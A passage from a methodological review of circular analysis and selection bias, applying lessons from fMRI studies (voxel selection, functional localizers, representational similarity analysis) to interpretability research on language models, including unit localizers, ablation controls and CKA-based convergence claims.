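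Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.68 to pass p < 0.001, so every correlation that passes looks strong even if the true value is 0.3. With 200 people, 0.23 is enough. The noise example suggests that both explanations are right, since selection creates the bias and the sample size determines whether it is 0.24 or 1.35. A small study that measures its effect on independent data gets a noisy estimate but not an inflated one, unless journals publish only the significant results.

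### Whether an effect exists, how large it is and where it is

Much of this dispute came from treating three questions as one. The first is whether an effect exists anywhere. A search across all units can answer this if it is validly corrected for multiple comparisons. Testing the selected units again on the same data adds no evidence, and it can hide the lack of a valid correction in the search.

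Even after a valid search, selection inflates the effect size measured on the same data, because units are more likely to pass a strict threshold when noise has raised their scores.

The amount of distortion in location varies. In the simulated brain, the cluster was in the right place, but noise partly determined its edge. In the pure noise example, the choice of units is entirely arbitrary. If the researcher repeated the selection on new prompts, only about 13 of the 1,311 units would be selected again. Checking this overlap is useful because a group of units can have a real average effect on new prompts even if many of them don't belong in the group.

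### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, denies that double dipping raises the rate of false positives. He distinguishes a null hypothesis about one unit from a joint null hypothesis, which a researcher would reject if any of many tests were significant. Suppose someone throws a 20-sided die until it shows an 8. The chance of at least one 8 in 20 throws is 64%, but the chance on the throw that showed an 8 was still 5%. Rubin argues that the error rate for a claim about one unit likewise refers to imagined repetitions of that one test, whatever other tests the researcher ran. Using the same result to motivate and support a hypothesis is circular, but Rubin considers this a theoretical error, not a statistical one.

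In the noise example, Rubin is right about the units individually. Testing all 131,072 units at a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly reject the null hypothesis for about 6,554 of them, or 5%. But the researcher reports only the 1,311 selected units, and the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for all of them. The rate would be 5% if the researcher tested the same units on new data, as in Rubin's imagined repetitions, but the reported p-values come from the data used to select the units.

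The simulated brain region is a harder case for Rubin because it involves a single hypothesis, that the region responds equally to A and B. The hypothesis was true in all 100 simulations and random noise was the only source of error, but the test rejected it 20 times instead of about five. The error rate would return to 5% only if the voxels stayed fixed across repetitions, but the actual procedure chooses them again each time. Rubin requires the second test's result to be independent of the first, and here it wasn't. The argument therefore supports some reuse of data, but not the common practice of selecting units for an effect and then testing that effect in the same data. It also concerns only error rates, so it doesn't justify inflated effect sizes.

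Meeting the independence condition takes some care. A researcher might select units that respond strongly to A and B together, then test the difference between them. The two contrasts look unrelated, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In the linear model from the first section, with independent and equally noisy observations, the requirement is

c_selectᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c_test = 0.

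For this pair of contrasts, the left side equals 1/n_A − 1/n_B, which is zero only if the two conditions have the same number of prompts. With 80 prompts for A and 20 for B, it is −0.0375. The average for B is noisier, so the selection favours units whose B average is high by chance, which makes B look stronger. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) examines one remedy, the flattened average, for recordings of brain waves. The researcher selects units on the average of all 100 prompts, regardless of condition. This weights A by 0.8 and B by 0.2, so the left side becomes 0.8/80 − 0.2/20 = 0.

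### Where interpretability runs the same risk

Ranking neurons by a contrast and then reporting how strongly the top ones respond on the same data repeats the error in the noise example, but with real activations. The same problem affects localizers that pick out "language units". Reporting accuracy at the best layer is a milder version. If a researcher tests a probe on 200 sentences at each of 32 layers, and no layer contains information about the label, each accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers would then score about 57% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Reporting the highest similarity among all pairs of layers in two networks produces the same upward bias.

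Steering directions are more vulnerable to double dipping. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model toward some behaviour. It is often the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat such weighting as a continuous form of selection, since every unit receives a weight instead of being included or excluded. With 50 prompts of each kind and 4,096 units that contain only independent noise, the resulting direction separates those same prompts by about √(2 × 4,096/50) = 12.8 standard deviations but doesn't separate new prompts. If the researcher also tries several layers and strengths and reports the best, the final score has to come from prompts that neither step used.

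The mistake that produced the false difference in jealousy can also occur with attention heads. A researcher might find the heads that score highest on English prompts, then compare their English scores with their scores on French prompts. Even if the heads respond identically to both languages, the English scores will tend to be higher because the heads were chosen for them. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a related error in which researchers group neurons by their initial activity and then analyse how each group changed. If a researcher groups heads by their scores before fine-tuning, those with unusually low scores will tend to score higher afterwards, and those with unusually high scores lower, even if fine-tuning did nothing to them.

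*Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* points out that researchers select stimuli, task settings and favourable conditions as well as voxels. An interpretability researcher who tries six tasks and writes up the one with the cleanest circuit has made a similar selection, and testing the circuit on new prompts from that task won't reveal this. A complete record of experiments would help. Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, released a decade of their laboratory's data on how the brain responds to visual symmetry. The average response was 1.14 microvolts in their published work and 0.80 in their unpublished work. They attribute the gap more to differences between the experiments than to publication bias, and readers can check this in the released data.

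### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to split the data:

1. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set before looking at any results. Keep related prompts on the same side, since prompts that share a template can leak information across the split.
2. Use the selection set freely to rank units, draw plots and try different thresholds.
3. Fix the list of units and the test.
4. Run the test once on the test set, and report the effect size from there. Anyone who goes back to change the list needs a new test set.

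Splitting the data leaves less for each step, which is a problem in neuroimaging because brain scans are expensive. Vul and colleagues note that part of this loss is offset because a single test on independent data needs no correction for thousands of comparisons. With a language model, researchers can usually get more data by writing more prompts.

How the data should be split also depends on what the claim is meant to generalize to. Vul and colleagues suggest selecting voxels with half of each person's scanning runs and measuring the correlation in the other half. This addresses noise in the scans, but both halves contain the same few people, so a chance link between personality and brain activity in that group can appear in both. Similarly, testing a model's units on new prompts can't show whether a result would hold in another training run.

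Cross-validation, which Méloux and colleagues used for their probes, uses the data more efficiently. The researcher must select the units afresh in each round, without looking at the held-out data. Selecting units once on all the prompts and then cross-validating a probe on those units would repeat the mistake from the object-picture experiment. Because each round may select different units, cross-validation evaluates the selection procedure rather than one particular list of units.

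Selective inference keeps all the data together and adjusts the p-value. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that suitable methods had yet to be developed, but statisticians have since produced them for many selection rules. In the simplest case, the researcher tests a unit only because its standardized difference z exceeded a cutoff c. The correct comparison is then with chance results that also exceeded the cutoff:

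p = P(Z ≥ z) / P(Z ≥ c).

With a selection cutoff of 2.326, the ordinary p-value of 0.00135 for z = 3 becomes 0.00135/0.01 = 0.135. The calculation requires an exact selection rule, so a researcher who browsed through plots until a head looked interesting can't use it.

A permutation test can handle more complicated selection rules if the researcher repeats the entire search after every shuffle of the labels. In the noise example with 240 prompts of each kind, the shuffled labels would also produce selected units with an average effect of about 0.24, so the original result would be unremarkable. The permutation test checks whether there is an effect, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its size.

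### A study that kept its prompts apart

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used separate prompts for each stage of a study of attention heads. In their task, a model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should supply "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they prefer the repeated name, "John". At the worst point, the version with 160 million parameters favoured the correct name on only 32% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that contribute to this error in four models:

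1. On one set of prompts, they replaced the output of each head in turn. They kept a head if this raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a name that wasn't in the sentence.
2. They ranked the remaining heads on a second set of prompts, then froze the list.
3. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with nothing in common. They used the first group, in sentences without a repeated name, to calculate each listed head's average output.
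4. On the second group, in sentences with a repeated name, they replaced the listed heads' outputs with those averages and measured the change in the model's preference.

The third step needs its own prompts because an output taken from a single other sentence could carry a particular name. The model might then improve because the researchers had inserted a name that competes with "John", not because they had removed a harmful contribution.

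In the released 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed the screening. About 36 would pass if each replacement were equally likely to raise or lower each of the two scores, independently of the other, so the count is not evidence of harmful heads. The evidence comes from the fourth step, where the model's score for the correct name rose by 0.80 relative to the repeated name (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13). The gains in the other three models ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, and all the intervals were above zero.

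The result was less certain on the stricter measure, the lead over both rivals. Heads had to improve this lead on the screening prompts to stay on the list. On the evaluation prompts, the interval for the listed heads together included zero in two of the four models. The intervals are wide partly because they are based on only three or four groups of sentence templates. Still, if Dahiya and Blondin had scored the heads on the screening prompts, they could easily have reported a clear improvement in all four models.

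They had also picked the worst checkpoint by looking for the lowest accuracy, which could exaggerate how low it was. When they chose the checkpoint with one set of names and evaluated it with another, they got the same checkpoint. With new names and new templates, the lowest accuracy was 34%, close to the original 32%.

New prompts could confirm that the listed heads were harmful, but not that they were copying a name. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first mention of the name that these heads read and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. In all four models, the heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name.

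## Functional localizers that look for language and social reasoning units

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds a brain region by what it responds to. The researcher contrasts two kinds of stimulus, such as faces and objects, marks the voxels in each person that respond more to one than the other, and then studies those voxels in a different experiment. Because the second experiment provides new data, the method avoids double dipping.

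Neuroscientists adopted localizers because regions with the same function lie in slightly different places in different people. Averaging many brains at fixed coordinates therefore mixes a region's response with those of its neighbours. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) compares this to studying the Gulf Stream, which oceanographers have to find first because its path shifts from month to month.

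Saxe and colleagues illustrated what the second experiment can add with work by Epstein and Kanwisher, who had found an area that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They then measured the same area's response to furnished rooms, empty rooms and the furniture on its own. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which suggested that the area responds to the layout of a space. Saxe and colleagues contrasted this with "voxel-sniffing", their name for double dipping with the single voxel that best shows a predicted difference.

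The standard language localizer comes from *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010). It contrasts sentences with lists of pronounceable nonwords, such as "florped". People may pay more attention to sentences, so a second experiment added a memory test, which should draw more attention to the nonwords because they are harder to remember. Across the 25 participants in the first two experiments, the contrast identified 13 regions, each present in at least 80% of people. A third experiment tested these regions in 12 new people, using speech as well as text.

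Fedorenko and colleagues criticized earlier language studies for two reasons. Some had used the same data to define regions and to measure them, and none had independently checked that its contrast picked out language regions. Using separate data solves the first problem but not the second.

### The 2006 debate over localizers

In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that separate localizers can be unnecessary and can give a biased picture of the brain. They preferred a factorial design, which crosses every level of one factor with every level of another. For example, people might see both faces and objects during each of two memory tasks, one easy and one hard. The researcher finds voxels that distinguish faces from objects, then tests in the same data whether the task changes their response. If the design is balanced, this test is independent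 of the voxel selection.

Saxe and colleagues replied that the size of the face effect would still be biased. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, answered that nobody would use the face effect to restrict a search for that same effect, and that analysing all the data together gives more statistical power than setting some aside. Statistical power is less of a concern for language models, where new prompts are easy to produce.

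Friston and Henson's objections about specificity and context apply directly to neural networks. They called it a tautology to report the selectivity of voxels chosen for being selective, because the same response may exist in places nobody examined. They also warned that a region's preference may depend on the task. A researcher who runs the localizer under only one task cannot separate the response to faces from the effect of the task. Saxe and colleagues agreed that one region alone cannot establish specificity, and recommended comparing several regions or adding a whole-brain search.

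### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localizer to language models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords.
2. Record the output of every transformer block, or layer, at the final token.
3. Compare the two kinds of stimulus at each unit with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both have the same variance.
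4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-values. In a model with 131,072 units, this is 1,310.

They then measured the chosen units on new sentences and nonwords, and on scrambled sentences and "jabberwocky" sentences, which keep their grammar but replace content words with nonwords. The responses resembled those of the human language network, and full sentences produced the strongest ones. The units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters. Three random sets of units had a different response profile.

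To test whether the units play a causal role, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated them in ten models and measured performance on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader test of language understanding. Removing 0.125% of units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it completed the phrase normally after losing random units.

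This is strong evidence that the units matter, but weaker evidence that they are specialized for language. Many people with damage to the language network can still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no such separation in language models, because a model without its language units cannot understand any prompt. Removing units that support all of a model's processing would have the same effect.

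### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

The same study tried two more localizers from neuroscience. One targets theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It contrasts ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. The other contrasts hard and easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which is active in people during many kinds of difficult tasks.

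Ablating the reasoning units hurt performance more on harder mathematics questions in three of ten models, and ablating the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four. The p-values in the paper's summary figure overstate the evidence because they cover only these models, which AlKhamissi and colleagues chose for showing the effect.

A team that included AlKhamissi followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). They tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They used the same ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories, and again contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. In each model they set three groups of units to zero, each containing 1% of the total:

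- the top units, with the highest activation for the task
- the bottom units, with the lowest
- random units, drawn 15 times per model

They tested the social units on three benchmarks of stories and conversations about false beliefs, and the arithmetic units on one text benchmark and two image benchmarks. On all six benchmarks, removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than removing the controls. On the text mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than removing the top units or the random ones.

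Jamaa and colleagues also removed the arithmetic units and tested the models on the three social benchmarks. Scores fell more on all three than when they removed the units from the social localizer. Saxe and colleagues had recommended this comparison between regions, and the social units failed it. The non-significant results are less conclusive, especially on the image benchmarks, where the comparison had only five models.

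### A larger set of social stimuli

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They asked whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). They had GPT-5 write 1,400 stimuli, 100 per condition, modelled on material from fMRI studies. The stimuli covered false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility.

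They built eight localizers from this material. Three of them used a strict rule from brain imaging, which scores a unit by its lowest t-value across all pairings of a target condition and a control condition. In 20 models, they ablated the chosen units and, separately, an equal number of control units with t-values near zero. They tested six predictions, averaging over models and localizers:

| Prediction about removing the social units | Estimate (95% interval) |
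|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) |
| They fall more than after removing control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic scores fall | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| They fall more than after removing control units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language scores do not fall | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Pragmatic scores fall more than general language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) |

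The first four predictions held, but the effect beyond the control was small. If 0.06 of a total drop of 0.25 is specific to the social units, removing units that barely respond to the contrast also causes about three quarters of the damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues counted the fifth prediction as supported because the interval includes zero, but it also includes a drop as large as the one in pragmatic scores. The sixth prediction, which compares the two drops directly, failed. The results therefore don't establish that the units matter more for social reasoning than for language in general.

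Only three of the eight localizers, two based on false beliefs and one on economic games, did more damage than their controls on both kinds of task. The localizers for communication did not, although they seem the closest to pragmatic reasoning.

### Units for grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven models for units that respond to particular grammatical phenomena. They used 67 phenomena from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For each phenomenon, they split the pairs in half and selected the top 1% of units separately in each half. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance. When they divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and repeated the procedure, the overlap was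 about 1%.

They then ablated the units from one half and tested the model on the other. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop in individual models ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. In the 2025 preprint of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the gap between the selected units and random ones depended on how many units the researchers removed. When they removed 0.5% of units, the drop was 5.34 points for the selected units and 0.97 for random ones. When they removed 5%, the drops were 15.17 and 12.72 points, so most of the damage at that level comes from removing so much of the network.

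Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how stable the unit selection was for a phenomenon and how large the ablation effect was. A localizer can therefore select nearly the same units every time even if other units matter more.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study and target | Stimuli per condition | Control units | Damage beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
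| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 | Random | Large in all ten models |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 | Random | In four of ten models |
| Jamaa and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 | Random and lowest activation | None significant |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, theory of mind | 100 | Weakest contrast | Small, for some localizers |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, grammar | 500 | Random | 5.9 points on average, near zero in one model |

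The number of stimuli probably explains part of the disagreement. With n stimuli per condition, noise in a unit's measured effect size has a variance of about 2/n. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ across units, the share of the variation in measured effects that is real is

τ² / (τ² + 2/n).

If τ is 0.3, the share is 31% with ten stimuli per condition, 82% with 100 and 92% with 240. A ranking based on ten stories would mostly reflect noise, and many units in the top 1% would be there by luck.

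Ten stories are enough in a brain partly because neuroscientists already know roughly where to look, and partly because each voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* describes selecting the top 10% of voxels within each of five areas drawn from the scans of 220 adults. The language model studies searched every layer without such a map.

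More stimuli are not enough, though, since the communication localizers failed with 100 per condition. The contrasts also differ in strength. Sentences differ from nonwords in almost everything that a language model processes, while a story about a mistaken person differs much less from a story about an outdated map.

The scoring method may also matter. Jamaa and colleagues required models to write out an answer, while the other studies compared the probabilities each model gave to the available options. An ablation that disrupts the answer's format would lower the score only when the model has to write out its answer. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

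### A clean selection can still use a poor contrast

None of these explanations involves double dipping, because the researchers chose units with one set of stimuli and tested them on another. The remaining problem is whether the contrast isolates the ability the units are named for.

False-belief stories describe people, use words such as "thinks", and require the reader to remember where an object was before someone moved it. A unit may respond more to them for any of these reasons, and it will respond the same way to new stories of the same type. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that ablating the social units affected entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and their states, in a similar way to theory of mind and pragmatics. They suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on this more basic ability.

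A better contrast changes less between target and control. In the economic-games material, the two share a story and differ only in the question. One story describes a computer glitch that turns a generous offer into an insulting one. The target question asks what the other player believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money the player ends up with. Even here, a unit could respond to the word "believes" in the question.

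The factorial design that Friston and Henson favoured would help. A researcher could write accurate and outdated versions of stories about beliefs and about photographs, which requires only two more sets of prompts. Units that track outdated information would respond to both kinds of outdated story, while units for false beliefs would respond more strongly to stories about outdated beliefs than to the other three kinds.

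The selection rule can also determine what a study finds. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for units that respond to the size of a number. Ranking units by their linear correlation with the number produced only units whose response steadily rises or falls. A ranking that allowed curved responses also found, in all 17 models, units that respond most strongly to a particular number. Both rankings used held-out data, but the linear one could not rank these units highly.

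### Random units are not always a fair control

A random control usually matches the selected units in number but not in layer or typical activation. Setting a unit to zero has a larger effect if its value is normally 50 than if it is normally 0.1, so zeroing the selected units may hurt performance more because their activations are larger. Kryvosheieva and colleagues reduced this concern by replacing units with their average values instead of zero, and still found larger drops in performance than for random units.

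The residual stream creates a further difficulty. All four localizer studies recorded the outputs of whole blocks, and each block adds to the stream that it receives. If h_l,i is coordinate i after block l, then

h_l,i = h_(l−1),i + u_l,i,

where u_l,i is the block's own contribution. A coordinate that separates sentences from nonwords after block 10 will usually still do so after block 11. The 131,072 units are really 4,096 coordinates measured at 32 depths, and the top 1,310 could come from as few as 41 coordinates. By contrast, 1,310 random units would involve about 1,130 different coordinates, most of them at a single layer.

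Zeroing a coordinate after one block erases what earlier blocks wrote there, but later blocks can write to it again, whereas zeroing it after every block removes it throughout the network. Ablation also removes more of the stream at a layer if the selected units are concentrated there. If half of them were in the same layer, ablation would remove 16% of the stream at that point, while a random set removes about 1% at each layer.

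For a fairer control, the researcher would pair each selected coordinate with a random one that has a similar typical activation, then ablate the random one at the layers where the selected one was chosen. If ablating the selected units still did more damage, neither the size of their activations nor their layers could easily explain the difference.

### Selectivity and causal importance

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, which measures how differently a unit responds to different classes of image. Earlier work had mostly measured selectivity in trained networks, but Leavitt and Morcos changed it during training by adding a loss term that rewarded or penalized it.

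In ResNet20, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In ResNet18, on a different set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. They concluded that selectivity in individual units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite later work that explains selective neurons as a remnant of early training. These results concern image classifiers, so they don't rule out important selective units in language models, but they show why a localizer needs an ablation test.

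Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in language models when they looked for units specific to Chinese or English. They first ranked units by an estimate of how much changing each one would affect the model's errors. Ablating the top Chinese units damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the reverse effect for English was significant in only five. They then ranked units in nine of the models by how much more active they were for one language. With this ranking, each language showed a significant effect in seven of the nine. A researcher could therefore conclude that English is rarely or usually localizable, depending on which ranking they used.

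Similarly, the title of *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* indicates that the human language network responds when people judge events without words, but that they don't need it to make these judgements.

### Reverse inference

Once researchers have named a set of units, they may treat its activity as evidence of the ability in the name. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack published an influential analysis of it in 2006. A localizer measures how likely a region is to be active given a mental process. Reverse inference needs the probability of the process given the activity, which also depends on how often the region is active for other reasons:

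P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active).

Suppose some "theory-of-mind units" are strongly active on 80% of prompts that require reasoning about beliefs and on 40% of other prompts. If half of all prompts require such reasoning, strong activity raises the probability that a given prompt requires it from 50% to 67%. If only 5% of prompts require it, the probability rises from 5% to just under 10%. In both cases the units are twice as likely to be strongly active on prompts that require belief reasoning, but in ordinary text their strong activity would usually occur without it.

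The same error can affect conclusions from ablation. Given the entity-tracking result, removing theory-of-mind units might impair a model's understanding of irony because those units keep track of who and what is in the story. The impairment alone would not be enough to show that the model understands irony by reasoning about minds.

Saxe and colleagues defended naming regions, but wrote that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". Friston and Henson thought the name "fusiform face area" had already led many people outside the field to assume that no other part of the brain processes faces. Researchers can run a language model on many unrelated tasks to estimate how often units named for one function are active for other reasons. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly did this by testing their language units on arithmetic and code. The theory-of-mind units need the same test on stories that involve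 people and moving objects but no false beliefs.

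## Representational similarity analysis and the claim that networks converge

A functional localizer finds units within one network, but it doesn't help a researcher compare two networks, because unit 500 in one has no counterpart in the other. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with voxels in different people and neurons in different species. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by first comparing the responses to different stimuli within each system. Two systems count as similar if the pairs of stimuli that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other, and likewise for pairs that produce different responses.

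Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set out RSA for neuroscience in 2008. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the researcher measures the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli, arranges the distances in a matrix, and compares the matrices of two systems. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early study in which people and monkeys looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The researchers scanned the people with fMRI and recorded from single neurons in the monkeys. No voxel corresponds to a monkey neuron, but both data sets yield a matrix with one row and one column per picture.

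### From activity patterns to a similarity score

Suppose two networks process pictures of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. We could measure the dissimilarity of two pictures as one minus the correlation between the activity patterns they produce. Each cell in this table gives the dissimilarity in network A, then in network B.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
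| Cat | | 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| Car | | | 0 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Truck | | | | 0 |

RSA usually compares the order of the pairs. In both networks, dog and cat are the most alike, car and truck come second, and cat and truck are the least alike. The networks order the other three pairs differently. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.83.

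There are only 24 ways to match B's four pictures with A's. Four of them, including the correct one, give a correlation of at least 0.83, so even a correlation this high has p = 4/24, or about 0.17.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, also compares similarity structure. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

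CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It became popular partly because it can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, confirmed this ability with five image classifiers.

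Neuroscientists knew that a similarity matrix can contain structure that doesn't come from the brain. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed that the usual fMRI analysis adds such spurious structure when it uses linear regression to estimate activity patterns from noisy scans. Researchers can read a neural network's activations directly, so they don't need this step, but similarity scores between networks have other biases.

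### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Similarity scores are the main evidence for the claim that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In their analogy to Plato's cave, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and a sufficiently capable model of either should recover the structure of that world. They suggested three reasons for convergence: fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

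Huh et al. first compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures that the image model placed closest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then recorded the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common, a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models.

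Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis is limited because different senses can capture different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, for example, so a model of touch and a model of vision may never fully converge.

Other researchers reported similar trends with CKA and related measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suspected that some of this growth in similarity was a by-product of model size. More capable models tend to have more units per layer and more layers, and either can raise a similarity score even when the representations have not become more alike.

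### Why wider networks score higher

Suppose two networks' activations are unrelated random numbers, and each unit has a variance of one. The true covariance between any unit in the first network and any unit in the second is zero. Measured on n inputs, however, it misses zero by a random amount with a variance of 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator squares these errors, so positive and negative ones can't cancel, and adds them up over every pair of units. If the networks have widths d_x and d_y, the expected total is

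d_x × d_y / (n − 1).

The denominator also grows with width, but too slowly to cancel the effect. For two networks of the same width d with normally distributed activations, CKA on unrelated data is approximately d/(n + d).

| Width of both networks | Expected total, 1,024 inputs | CKA on unrelated data, 1,024 inputs | CKA on unrelated data, 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
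| 1,024 | 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 16,400 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The units of a real network are correlated, so its activations behave as if they had fewer dimensions. This makes the baseline lower than in the table, but the bias is in the same direction.

The effect also occurs when two networks share a signal. Suppose the shared signal would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited data. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.40 at a width of 256 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096. A plot of these scores against model size would appear to show convergence, although the true similarity is constant.

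Some measures are much less vulnerable. For unrelated data, the expected mutual nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, this is about 0.01 at any width. Gröger and colleagues also found that RSA stays near zero on unrelated data when it uses a rank correlation, as in the example with four pictures.

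### Why deeper networks score higher

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This is a form of double dipping, like reporting a probe's accuracy at its best layer.

If the models have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B comparisons. Let μ be the average score on unrelated data and σ a measure of how widely the scores vary. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

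μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. This is an upper limit, and it holds even if the scores for neighbouring layers are correlated. For independent, normally distributed scores, the maximum does grow at roughly this rate. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960 pairs, and the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above it.

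The growth is slow, and correlation between layers slows it further. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the two effects add up. The search then picks the highest of more scores, each of which is already too high.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with a permutation test that repeats the search across layers:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
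2. Shuffle the inputs to one model, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffled order for all of that model's layers.
3. Recalculate every pair of layers and keep the highest score again.
4. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5% of the results.
5. Report (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ.

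In the example with a true similarity of 0.25, the threshold would be close to the baseline for unrelated data, which is 0.20 for the narrow networks and 0.80 for the wide ones. The calibrated scores would be (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25 and (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.25, so the apparent convergence disappears.

The second and third steps matter because the null distribution has to come from the same statistic that the researcher reports. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately on random data and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the number of layers.

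Gröger and colleagues trace this correction to Westfall and Young's 1993 work on resampling and to Nichols and Holmes's 2002 primer on permutation tests for brain imaging, where the search runs over voxels instead of pairs of layers. They write that nobody had yet applied the correction to representational similarity, even though both it and the similarity analysis were already in use in brain imaging.

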